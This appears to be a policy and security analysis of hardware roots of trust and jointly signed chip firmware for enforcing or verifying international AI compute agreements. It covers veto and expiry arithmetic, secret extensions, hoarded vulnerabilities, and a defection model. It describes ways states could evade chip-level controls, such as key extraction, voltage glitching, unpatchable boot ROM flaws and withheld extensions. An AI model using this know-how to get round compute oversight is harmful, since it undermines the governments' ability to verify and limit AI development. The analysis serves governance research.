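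Hygon changed the security features. Its processors support SM2, SM3 and SM4, the Chinese standards for signatures, hashing and encryption. AMD's processors can encrypt the memory of a rented virtual machine and attest to it, and Hygon sells its own version of this feature. The certificates in AMD's version lead up to an AMD root key, while those in Hygon's lead up to a Hygon root key, which certifies a signing key that certifies each chip.

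This goes much further than an OpenTitan transfer, because Hygon decides which chips are genuine and AMD has no key that could certify a fake one. But changing the keys doesn't fix flaws in the design. In 2019 researchers extracted attestation keys from first-generation EPYC processors by exploiting flaws in the security processor's firmware. A licensee of that design would have had to check whether its own chips had the same flaws. It would also have to look for any backdoor the original designer had planted, and its licence might not allow it to inspect the whole design.

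Licences also depend on the seller's government. In June 2019 the United States put Hygon and its affiliates on a trade blacklist, and AMD said it would not license newer designs to them. Hygon kept developing the designs it already had. A state that wants to take over the root of trust through a licence can therefore keep the technology it has received, but it can't count on getting the next generation.

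### When the Prover owns the chip

Hygon's root key may reassure the Chinese government, but it gives the US government no reason to believe a Hygon chip's report, because the designer, the certificate authority and the data centre operator would all be under Chinese jurisdiction.

A transfer that covers only the owner's firmware is less damaging to the Verifier. Suppose a Chinese company takes ownership of an OpenTitan chip with an American creator. The creator's extension still measures the Chinese bootloader and configuration, and the chip certifies the result with a chain that leads back to the creator. An American Verifier can therefore see which bootloader is running, even though it doesn't control who signs it. The company could write a bootloader that reports false hashes for all later software, but that bootloader's own hash would not match the one the Verifier had approved.

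The Verifier would have to read the bootloader's code before approving it and check it again after every change. OpenTitan's owner configuration can also reset the minimum firmware version. A Prover could use this to bring back an old version that both sides had approved but that now has a known flaw. The Verifier would have to withdraw its approval of such versions promptly.

So the Verifier loses little if a Prover takes over the upper layers of firmware, provided that the Verifier trusts the layer that measures them. If the Prover also takes over the ROM extension or the device certificates, the Verifier loses its only independent evidence. Unfortunately, control of these is what a Prover most wants to take from a foreign creator.

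A Prover can attack the chip in a laboratory no matter who holds the keys, and CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

### Joint ownership

The two states could instead own the chip jointly. OpenTitan defines the silicon owner as an "entity or entities", and its transfer procedure does not require a single government to hold the private keys. With a threshold signature scheme, each government would hold a share of the private key, and the chip would check signatures against one ordinary owner key.

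OpenTitan's draft also describes a hybrid key, which combines an ordinary elliptic-curve key with one designed to resist quantum computers. If the chip required both signatures, each government could hold one of the two keys, without threshold cryptography. But the government with the elliptic-curve key would have the weaker veto if its rival built a large quantum computer. According to a comment in the draft's code, only the elliptic-curve version currently works for ownership.

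Each government would want to be sure that the other couldn't remove it as a joint owner. They could choose the setting that disables the chip's unlock key, so that every configuration change needed a new version signed by the joint owner. OpenTitan's fixed-owner mode rules out transfers, but it stores the owner's keys in the ROM extension, so whoever signs that extension could replace the owner with an update.

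Caliptra's two signatures could serve a similar purpose if the vendor and the owner were on opposite sides. The existing roles would work for an American chip in China. For an American chip in the United States, China would have to hold the owner's key to a machine it didn't own or operate. American companies would probably dislike this, even though the key would let China block new firmware but not access the machine's data. The governments would also have to disable any vendor override so that an American vendor couldn't remove the Chinese key.

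Hillier and Zhang suggest a looser arrangement for cloud customers. The tenant holds the key that checks firmware, and the machine's owner holds the key that locks it in place. In an agreement between states, the Verifier could be the tenant and the Prover the owner. The Prover could discard the Verifier's key at any time, but the chip's next report would show the change. This suits an agreement that states may leave openly but not break in secret, rather than one meant to stop them from leaving.

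Joint ownership is better for verification than ownership by either state alone, because neither can change the owner's firmware without the other's consent. But it leaves the creator's powers unchanged. The governments would also need joint control of the key that signs the ROM extension, and they would have to agree on the boot ROM before manufacture. This seems feasible for a small guarantee processor that both sides commissioned, but much less feasible for a GPU whose maker already has its own customers and keys.

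If the governments later stopped cooperating, a jointly owned chip would keep working. It checks a stored signature each time it starts, so neither government could shut it down by refusing to sign a new one. But both would still have to approve any change to its firmware, even to repair a dangerous flaw.

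## Firmware signed by several governments

Whoever signs a chip's firmware decides what the chip does once its first, unchangeable code has run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) explains that firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can turn off attestation, encryption and memory isolation. A government that controls the signing key can issue an update that miscounts operations, copies secrets or stops the machine, and the chip will accept it as genuine.

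Rival governments could avoid this by freezing the firmware permanently, but then they could never repair a flaw or adapt the rules to new kinds of AI. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the security processor in a FlexHEG device should accept an update only if a quorum of authorised parties had signed it. Aarne and Petrie later worked out how governments might run such a scheme. The scheme addresses the fears of false reports and leaks fairly well, since a state can refuse to sign firmware it suspects of either. The fear of shutdown is harder to remove, and one part of the scheme makes it worse.

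### How an update would work

Aarne and Petrie start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose signatures the device requires before it will accept new firmware or rules. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

1. The approvers agree on new rules and publish the source code. Each compiles the code with its own tools and checks that everyone gets the same file.

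2. Each approver signs a hash of the file. The file includes a version number and a lifetime, for which Aarne and Petrie suggest three months.

3. The owner installs the file. The guarantee processor checks each signature against the public keys it holds and runs the firmware only if every approver has signed.

4. A clock on the device counts down the lifetime. When the time runs out, the device locks until the owner installs either newer firmware or an extension, which is a signed statement that prolongs the life of the current version. An extension needs fewer signatures than new firmware, perhaps a majority.

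Checking the signatures is the easy part. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) does it in a few dozen lines of pseudocode, which ignore unknown signers and count each approver once. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) tested a similar rule for installing software on robots, where a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator might all have to approve. The system caught the same share of attacks whether it required one signature, two out of three or all three.

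In the robot system, each party signs separately. Rival governments would probably want separate signatures too, because anyone with the file can then see who approved it. An ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which holders took part.

If every approver must sign, someone who steals one key can't change the firmware. Losing a key is more serious, because the update that would replace it must be signed with the lost key. The factory should therefore load a spare public key for each approver.

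### Why the firmware expires

A reporting agreement doesn't need expiry dates. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates would be enough, because a chip's attestation report shows which rules it is running. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules, an owner could escape a new limit by never installing it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the owner could also block a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the device. The only reliable way to stop the chip is therefore to give it a permission that expires.

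A renewable licence could serve the same purpose if it specified the oldest firmware version allowed. Neither licences nor updates require an internet connection. A secret data centre could receive them through a data diode, a one-way link that would let nothing leak out. But the device needs a trustworthy clock. If the clock counted only working time, an owner could leave chips idle and use the saved hours later under the old rules.

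Short lifetimes burden the operators, but long ones let an owner put off adopting a new rule. In three months, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the notification threshold in the 2023 American executive order. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the first versions of the firmware, which are most likely to have bugs, and longer ones as it matures. Lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI development began to outpace the rules.

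### Who can impose a change and who can block one

Approvers could also decide by vote. Suppose there are n votes and a change needs k of them. Any group with k votes can impose a change. A group can block one if fewer than k votes remain without it, so blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. If a change needs four of five votes, it can still pass if one state refuses, but not if two do. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.) Under a unanimity rule, k equals n, so any single vote is a veto.

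States need not have equal numbers of votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state would need four votes to have a veto, so at most two states could have one. That arrangement might suit the United States and China better than it would suit other states.

A major power without a veto would have good reason to worry. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that power, over a political dispute or to make it share its technology. The others might even remove the power from the scheme, because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who signs later updates and how many signatures they need. Under a two-out-of-three rule, two blocs could sign an update that deleted the third bloc's key.

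Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. This would protect an outvoted state only if updates passed by the smaller majority could change data but not code, since new code could rewrite the voting rule. Changes to the list of approvers should presumably need everyone's consent.

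Requiring unanimity slows decisions and makes new restrictions harder to adopt. A restriction takes effect only if the approver least worried about the risk agrees to it, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them isn't worried at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, which would give them a stake without adding dozens of vetoes.

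They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, since this could stop that state from becoming dangerously powerful. States might accept this if they were uncertain which of them would be outvoted, but the United States and China could each make a good guess.

### Three blocs and an expiring rule

If the approvers can't agree on new firmware before the old version expires, every device locks. An approver could exploit the deadline by demanding concessions in return for its signature. Extensions are meant to prevent this, but the approvers have to decide how many signatures an extension needs.

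Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the three approvers, and new firmware needs all three signatures.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can force the devices to lock | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Nobody, because all three must sign |

If an extension needs only one government's signature, no government can block it, but any of them can secretly extend the old version and keep using it after all three have approved stricter rules. Requiring all three signatures prevents this, but lets each government threaten to shut down the whole system by refusing to sign.

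The same arithmetic applies to any number of approvers. If there are n approvers and an extension needs e signatures, then e approvers can keep the old rules in force, and n − e + 1 can make them expire by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. To prevent a single approver from doing either, both numbers must be at least two, which requires at least three approvers. An agreement between the United States and China alone therefore has no safe setting, because either state can cheat in secret if an extension needs one signature, and either can stop all the chips if it needs two.

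A third approver helps only if it is independent. If the European Union always sided with the United States, the two of them could force a shutdown or keep the old rules, and China could do neither.

The United States and the European Union might not even have to stop their own machines. An extension is only a file, so they could sign one and not give China a copy. Their chips would keep running while China's locked. A treaty could require approvers to publish every extension, but a chip cannot check whether they have.

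Aarne and Petrie are most worried about an approver that has found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anything and disable everyone else's chips. Secure boot does not fully prevent such a bypass. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

### Exposing or preventing a secret extension

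Software engineers have long dealt with a similar problem called a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps supplying a computer with old files so that it never detects a newer version that might fix a flaw. The Update Framework, a standard for secure software updates, is designed to let the computer detect such an attack. One defence is a regular signed message, or "heartbeat", confirming that the files are current. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls heartbeats the framework's most controversial part because they address such a narrow threat.

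The framework is also meant to protect users from an attacker who has stolen fewer keys than required. An approver that can extend firmware on its own already has enough keys to sign its own heartbeats, so governments would need other remedies.

Each chip could attest to which firmware version it was running, and inspectors would notice an old one. But a state could show inspectors only the chips running the new rules and claim that the others had been lost in transit, when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a separate licence for each chip and issuing none for the missing ones. The rivals would then want proof that nobody had issued a licence for those chips. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that held the private key, since a signature can prove only that someone signed.

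With rollback protection, a chip stores the number of its latest firmware version in protected memory and refuses to run anything older. This stops a state from reporting the new version to an inspector and then going back to the old one. It doesn't affect chips that never received the new version, and it gives a small advantage to whoever updates last, because a state that waited until its rivals had updated would, for a few weeks, be the only one still able to break the new rules.

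The two sides could reduce this advantage by taking turns. Petrie and colleagues suggest in their 2025 report that parties making matching commitments could apply them to a few devices at a time. Each side might update a tenth of its chips and prove it had done so before the other side updated its next tenth.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor. The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two updates or extensions whose lifetimes conflicted. They leave the details to further research.

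A rival would have to trust the signing device. Governments have good reason to generate their keys in modules from their own suppliers, but their rivals couldn't tell whether such a module counted signatures accurately or whether the state had kept a copy of the key. Even an innocent backup would be dangerous, because the backup device would have no record of what the first one had signed. The approvers could build and inspect the signing devices together, which is far more practical than opening thousands of AI chips because they would need only a handful of devices. But each state would then have to keep its key in a device that its rivals had helped build.

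None of these remedies is complete. With three independent approvers, the best protection is probably to require two signatures for an extension and have every known chip report its version. A state that wanted to secretly keep the old rules would then need both an accomplice and hidden chips.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

The harshest response to expired firmware is to lock the chip completely. The chip could instead fall back on a baseline ruleset, a limited set of computations that it always allows. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

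Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing that the baseline might permit. The first is any work on a small cluster whose outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one. Determined criminals could get that much computing power anyway, so allowing it would do little harm. The second is any workload that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that serve existing models to users might then run on the baseline all the time, and only developers would need a current licence.

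A generous baseline would weaken the threat of a shutdown. Hospitals and banks could keep using their AI systems while the approvers argued, and the agreement might not need extensions. States might also be more willing to give up their vetoes, since a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. Major powers would probably still refuse an indefinite halt to their most advanced research.

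The main weakness is that nobody can withdraw the baseline, so nobody can reliably repair it. If a researcher found a way to link many "small" clusters into a large one, owners could keep using the faulty version indefinitely. A model that seemed safe when the authorities signed it might later prove dangerous. If any single state could add workloads to the list, it could exempt itself from the rules. Petrie and Aarne add that a baseline set too high would leave little for the agreement to control, and one set too low would hardly differ from having none. Aarne and Petrie expect the first FlexHEG devices to do without a baseline because it would be so hard to build.

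### Rules that can only loosen

Approvers might also worry less about future rules if the firmware limited what those rules could be. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against, say, updates that disadvantage a particular state. A ratchet, which allows the rules to become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to define. If the rule is a maximum number of operations, the chip only has to check that the new number is at least as large as the old one. Checking whether one long program is more permissive than another is much harder. The approvers could avoid that problem by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom.

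With a ratchet, no coalition could use a later update to tighten the limits on a rival. But the approvers also couldn't respond to a new danger, or force owners to install a repair if the original firmware had failed to block something it should have.

The approvers would therefore have to start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments doing this after a major AI accident, when they agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about how large it was. The first chips would refuse all large computations, and later updates would permit specific kinds as experts judged them safe. Even this could fail, because as developers learned to do more with the same amount of computing, work below the original limit might become dangerous, and the approvers could not lower the limit.

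### Extortion or consent

An approver that can block an extension can ask for something in return for its signature, such as an end to sanctions or access to better chips. A threat to withhold the signature would be more credible from a state with less to lose from a shutdown. If American companies owned most of the locked chips, China might be able to wait longer than the United States. Ansari raises a related objection to remote shutdown in general, that many states will find it unacceptable to give any one authority so much leverage.

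Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for a veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major powers, and a veto would make their consent necessary. They add that some people might welcome an approver using this leverage to demand better safety or a fairer division of the benefits. They think a veto is more workable if it covers only the chips used for research and development and a baseline keeps the chips behind everyday services running.

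The argument from consent is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and delay would do little harm. It is much weaker for a routine renewal. A state with no objection to the research may refuse to sign a three-month extension because the other states badly need its signature that week, and this kind of blackmail has the same effect on the chip as a principled refusal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives each member of its Executive Council a veto over the decisions of a technical body. Changes can stay in force beyond an initial period only with the Council's approval. Approvers could copy this by letting a majority sign an emergency restriction that lapses after a few weeks unless everyone agrees to keep it. This would let them respond quickly to a danger without giving the majority permanent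 power over the rest.

### Vetoes in the UN Security Council

The United States, China and Russia can already veto one another's proposals in the United Nations Security Council, as can Britain and France. A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from any of these five permanent members.

Vetoes have also ended Council mandates that needed renewal. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a peacekeeping force in Macedonia, a few weeks after Macedonia had established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China said the force had done its job, but many other governments saw the veto as a punishment. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date.

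A veto can also force a change instead of blocking one. In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran once Iran had carried out the first steps of a nuclear deal. The sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint from a party to the deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so permanent members friendly to Iran could not use their vetoes to protect it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when nobody agrees. For chip firmware, the choice between locking the chip, extending its old rules and falling back on a baseline may matter more than the number of signatures.

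The analogy fails on enforcement. Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions on Iran as invalid, and states have gone to war without the Council's approval. A state can defy a resolution on the day it passes, but to get around a locked chip it would have to break the chip's protections or build new chips without them, which takes time.

A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto in the Council, but if a chip needs every signature, a missing one has the same effect as a refusal. The approver might have objected, lost its key or suffered a cyberattack. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for schemes in which several parties must approve a training run, and notes that no prototype of such a scheme exists. Council members also vote in public, whereas an approver can sign an extension in secret.

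Governments would avoid many of these problems if they used jointly signed firmware only to report on computing and left enforcement to diplomacy. The firmware would not need to expire, so a deadlock would leave the old rules in place and the machines running. Aarne and Petrie also think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one the chips enforced. A state that discovered the other side cheating could abandon the limits at once, whereas under enforced rules its own chips would remain limited while the other side pulled ahead.

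## Withheld vulnerabilities and blocked patches

A state that finds a flaw in a shared root of trust can report it, so that the others can repair their chips, or keep it secret and use it. Suppose the United States and China both run firmware that limits the size of training runs, and both must sign any change. American engineers then find a way around the limit. If they report the flaw, both countries install a patch and the United States gains no advantage. If they keep it secret, American data centres can exceed the limit while their chips still report compliance. If China eventually notices and asks for new firmware, the United States can refuse to sign it.

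A patch would do little in the American data centres anyway, because the owner of a compromised chip decides what it runs. The missing signature would matter more in China, which could not fix the same flaw if it let outsiders copy secrets from Chinese chips. If China decided to drop the limits too, it would need firmware without them, and the United States could veto that as well. Aarne and Petrie worry that the cheating state could become the only one the rules did not bind, and they think this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to many key states.

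### How the two governments handle flaws

Both governments already face this choice with ordinary software. American agencies that find a zero-day, a flaw the product's maker doesn't know about, must, with some exceptions, submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. A board of officials from about ten departments and agencies weighs how widely the product is used, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how likely an adversary is to find it. The board then either tells the maker or keeps the flaw secret and reconsiders a year later. The NSA, which does much of the government's hacking, is also the board's secretariat.

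The public learns little about the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten had first come before the board in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them for a while. The office did not know how many of the 39 the makers had patched. The number of flaws the government kept is secret, so the 39 could be most of what it found or a small part. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes let agencies withhold some flaws from review. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the process has to change because AI will soon uncover many more flaws.

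Since September 2021, China has required companies that make hardware or software for networks to report any flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, often before a patch exists. Researchers may tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its own product, but may not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the company had told Log4j's American maintainers but not the ministry. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained why Chinese hackers were using more zero-days, although it inferred this from the timing.

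The American and Chinese rules on disclosing vulnerabilities would both suit a shared root of trust badly. American officials could lawfully keep a flaw in it secret for years. A Chinese company that made the chip would have to tell its government about each flaw within two days, possibly before the American government knew about it. A treaty could require both governments to disclose such flaws to each other, but neither could check whether the other's intelligence agencies were withholding any.

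The United States has also started collecting more reports of flaws from industry. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026 as a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws discovered by AI. To speed up repairs, it passes confirmed flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But the executive order behind Gold Eagle gave the NSA's director a role in setting it up, and Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify how long findings would stay among the participants. Chinese officials would probably be as suspicious of this as American officials are of the two-day rule.

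### How long a flaw stays secret

A withheld flaw loses much of its value once someone else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that developed them. On average, the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

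Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined records of more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers, Android and a common encryption library, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, so they would have missed a second government that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied programs that many people search for flaws, often for rewards, so their figure may be too high for obscure firmware. A root of trust has less code than a browser and attracts fewer researchers, so Ablon and Bogart's figure is the better starting point, although an international agreement would draw more attention to the root of trust. If each firmware version were used for three months, as Aarne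 and Petrie suggest, a flaw that lasted 6.9 years would remain through 27 versions unless one of them happened to remove it.

Both studies are older than the AI systems that now find flaws in large numbers. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2* quotes an April 2026 claim by Anthropic, an American AI company, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in open-source software its developers considered secure, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. A ProPublica story in Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* archive reports that in April alone the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. In July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a monthly record according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch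 playbook* (2026).

This is good evidence that old flaws in popular software no longer stay hidden as long as they did in 2017. It is weaker evidence about roots of trust, because companies keep much of the firmware secret and some flaws are in the circuits. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) predicts that AI will expose flaws that states have hoarded for years and cut off some of their intelligence.

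AI also helps a state that hoards vulnerabilities, because the state with the better model can search the shared firmware first. Anthropic initially offered Mythos only to selected organisations. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed significantly below the best models on preliminary cyber tests, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. But a researcher had already used Kimi K3 to discover new flaws. China could therefore expect to find some of the same flaws as the United States, but perhaps only after the United States had used them for several months.

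### The record of broken roots of trust

Researchers have broken commercial roots of trust, and the confidential-computing features that depend on them, many times.

| Published | Product | What researchers could do | Repair for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Intel processors with SGX, a confidential-computing feature | Extract attestation keys | Updates and new keys |
| 2018 | NVIDIA's Tegra X1, used in the Nintendo Switch | Take control during the first stage of start-up | None |
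| 2019 | Apple's chips for the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X | Take control during the first stage of start-up | None |
| 2021 | AMD's EPYC server processors | Extract the secrets behind attestation keys | No complete repair |
| 2024 | AMD's EPYC server processors | Forge attestation reports | Firmware update |
| 2025 | Intel and AMD server processors | Extract attestation keys | None planned when published |

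The 2025 row refers to TEE.fail, one of three physical attacks on confidential computing that researchers published that autumn, along with Battering RAM and WireTap. The cheapest attack needed about $50 of equipment, and the others needed no more than about $1,000. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the processor next to the GPU, but it did not extract a key from the GPU itself. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks. A Prover that owns its servers would have all the access these attacks need.

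A small open design such as OpenTitan gives attackers fewer places to look for flaws than a server processor does. But the public record includes only attacks that somebody chose to publish, and a government with a better one would have kept it secret. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by states among the field's open challenges.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

The Tegra and iPhone flaws were in the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon. A later update can't fully compensate, because an attacker can take control before the chip loads it. Some chips have a few write-once fuses that can replace small parts of the ROM code. On the Switch, these fuses could protect consoles still in the factory but not the millions already sold.

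Stolen keys can also cause permanent damage, depending on which key is stolen. A firmware update gives an H100 a new attestation key, and a Verifier can reject reports signed with the old one. But a thief who has extracted the secret in the chip's fuses can calculate the new key too. Researchers who attacked AMD's processors in 2021 showed they could derive valid keys for any firmware version.

If a flaw can't be patched, there is no patch for a government to block by withholding its signature, but the governments would have to replace the chips or stop trusting them. Replacing 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. A separate guarantee processor would be much cheaper to make, but its tamper-resistant enclosure could make it hard to swap. A boot ROM flaw would be most valuable to a state that found it during a joint design review and said nothing, because the flaw would then stay in every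 chip as long as it was in use.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement on AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rival states. Winning an unrestricted race is worth U(W). P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the state that defects first goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

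U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

They set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. This gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so defection is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie argue that if the other side detects cheating quickly, it can soon join the race, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. A race without coordination would presumably be more dangerous than that. Their value for winning, U(W) = 1.5, is harder to defend. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for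 a state that wants only to keep what it has.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Chance of winning above which defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would abandon the agreement even if it then had to race on equal terms. But a state never gains from defecting if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). For a U(W) of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, not 67 per cent, so the agreement is more robust in their main example than they claim.

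A withheld flaw raises P(W|D) because it delays detection. Suppose a state needs a year of secret work to build a large lead, and its chance of winning is 85 per cent if nobody else finds the flaw during that year and 50 per cent if somebody does. (These odds are illustrative.) At the RAND rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, its overall chance of winning is 0.943 × 0.85 + 0.057 × 0.5, or 83 per cent. At a rate of 20 per cent, it is 78 per cent. Defection is worthwhile in both cases. The rate would have to exceed about 31 per cent to bring the chance below 74 per cent, where defection stops being worthwhile. AI may already have pushed the rate that high for popular open-source software, but nobody knows the rate for security-chip firmware.

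### Why blocking is more fragile than reporting

A state that discovers cheating can respond faster if its own chips only report than if they also enforce the rules, so Aarne and Petrie expect P(W|D) to be higher under enforced rules. They worry most about software or firmware flaws, which might let a state free a very large number of chips at once. Physical tampering would probably be slower, since workers would have to open the chips one by one.

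Aarne and Petrie also describe a case in which enforcement would be safer than reporting. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, the victim would learn of the cheating too late under a reporting agreement. They don't find this scenario plausible at present.

The stability condition measures only the temptation to cheat, but a state also has to consider the chance that its rival already knows of a secret flaw. Suppose, with the same values, that such a rival would have an 85 per cent chance of winning under enforced rules. Its victim would then have a 15 per cent chance, worth 1.35 × 0.15, or about 0.2, while staying out of the agreement and racing on even terms is worth 1.35 × 0.5, or about 0.68. A state should therefore refuse to join if it thinks there is more than a 41 per cent chance that its rival knows of such a flaw and will use it. If a reporting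 agreement held the cheating state's chance of winning to 60 per cent, this threshold would rise to 71 per cent, so a state could join despite much more suspicion of its rival.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several weaknesses in their model. A government would probably rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the threshold for defection in their main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. The model also treats defection as a single act that ends the agreement, while real states could refuse an inspection or quietly study ways to break the chips. The model fits hoarding especially badly, because a state can keep a flaw as insurance for years without breaking any limit on AI.

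Another problem is that the agreement looks more stable in the model when the race is more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a reporting agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use large numbers of unrestricted chips for forbidden work. In the model, that danger is a reason to cooperate, which is reasonable if both governments see it. But if one government thinks the risk is near zero, it has no such reason, and the other still faces the same danger.

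### Making a secret flaw less useful

Governments could pay outsiders to find flaws before a hostile state can use them. Aarne and Petrie would let security researchers obtain randomly selected devices to attack. Apple raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $2 million in 2025, and two governments protecting billions of dollars' worth of chips could afford to offer more. Bounties would make outsiders more likely to find flaws that an intelligence agency already knew about, which would shorten the time it could keep them secret, though they would not persuade the agency to report them. China would first have to change its rules or interpret them to allow such reports, because they bar Chinese researchers from sending an unpublished flaw to a foreign body that did not make the product. The treaty could address this by naming the joint body as the chip's maker, but Chinese law might then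 require that body to report every flaw to the ministry within two days.

Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which experts try to break a system before anyone relies on it, and mention intelligence agencies among the possible testers. In a joint exercise, each government would have a reason to hide the most useful flaws it found. If the teams worked separately, the overlap between their lists would at least suggest how many flaws were missing from both. Suppose an American team reported 20 flaws, a Chinese team reported 30, and 12 appeared on both lists. The Chinese team found 12 of the 20 American flaws, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all flaws, there are about 50 in total, and 12 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and a state would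 hold back the hard ones.

To stop a state from blocking a repair, the agreement could let a majority of the approvers release a temporary patch, but a coalition could disguise a new restriction as a repair. Another option is to let each government lift the limits on its own chips after 30 days' public notice. A state that discovered cheating could rejoin the race a month later, regardless of what its rival signed. This would give up much of the binding force that makes enforced rules attractive, but that seems reasonable if the alternative is to leave one side trapped.

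Any patch would have to reach the chips quickly, because attackers can study it to learn what it repairs. Axios reports that AI may leave organisations only hours to act after a flaw becomes public. SecurityWeek (2026) cites an estimate from Mandiant, a security company, that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before it is disclosed. It also cites a Verizon finding that the median time to fix a flaw already under attack is 43 days. Joint approval would add another delay, and every government reviewing the patch would know about the flaw while the chips were still vulnerable. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), an article whose abstract appears on Schneier on Security, calls for disclosure to become "a coordinated national and international resilience effort". Such coordination would help with accidental delays, but it depends on governments wanting the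 flaw fixed.

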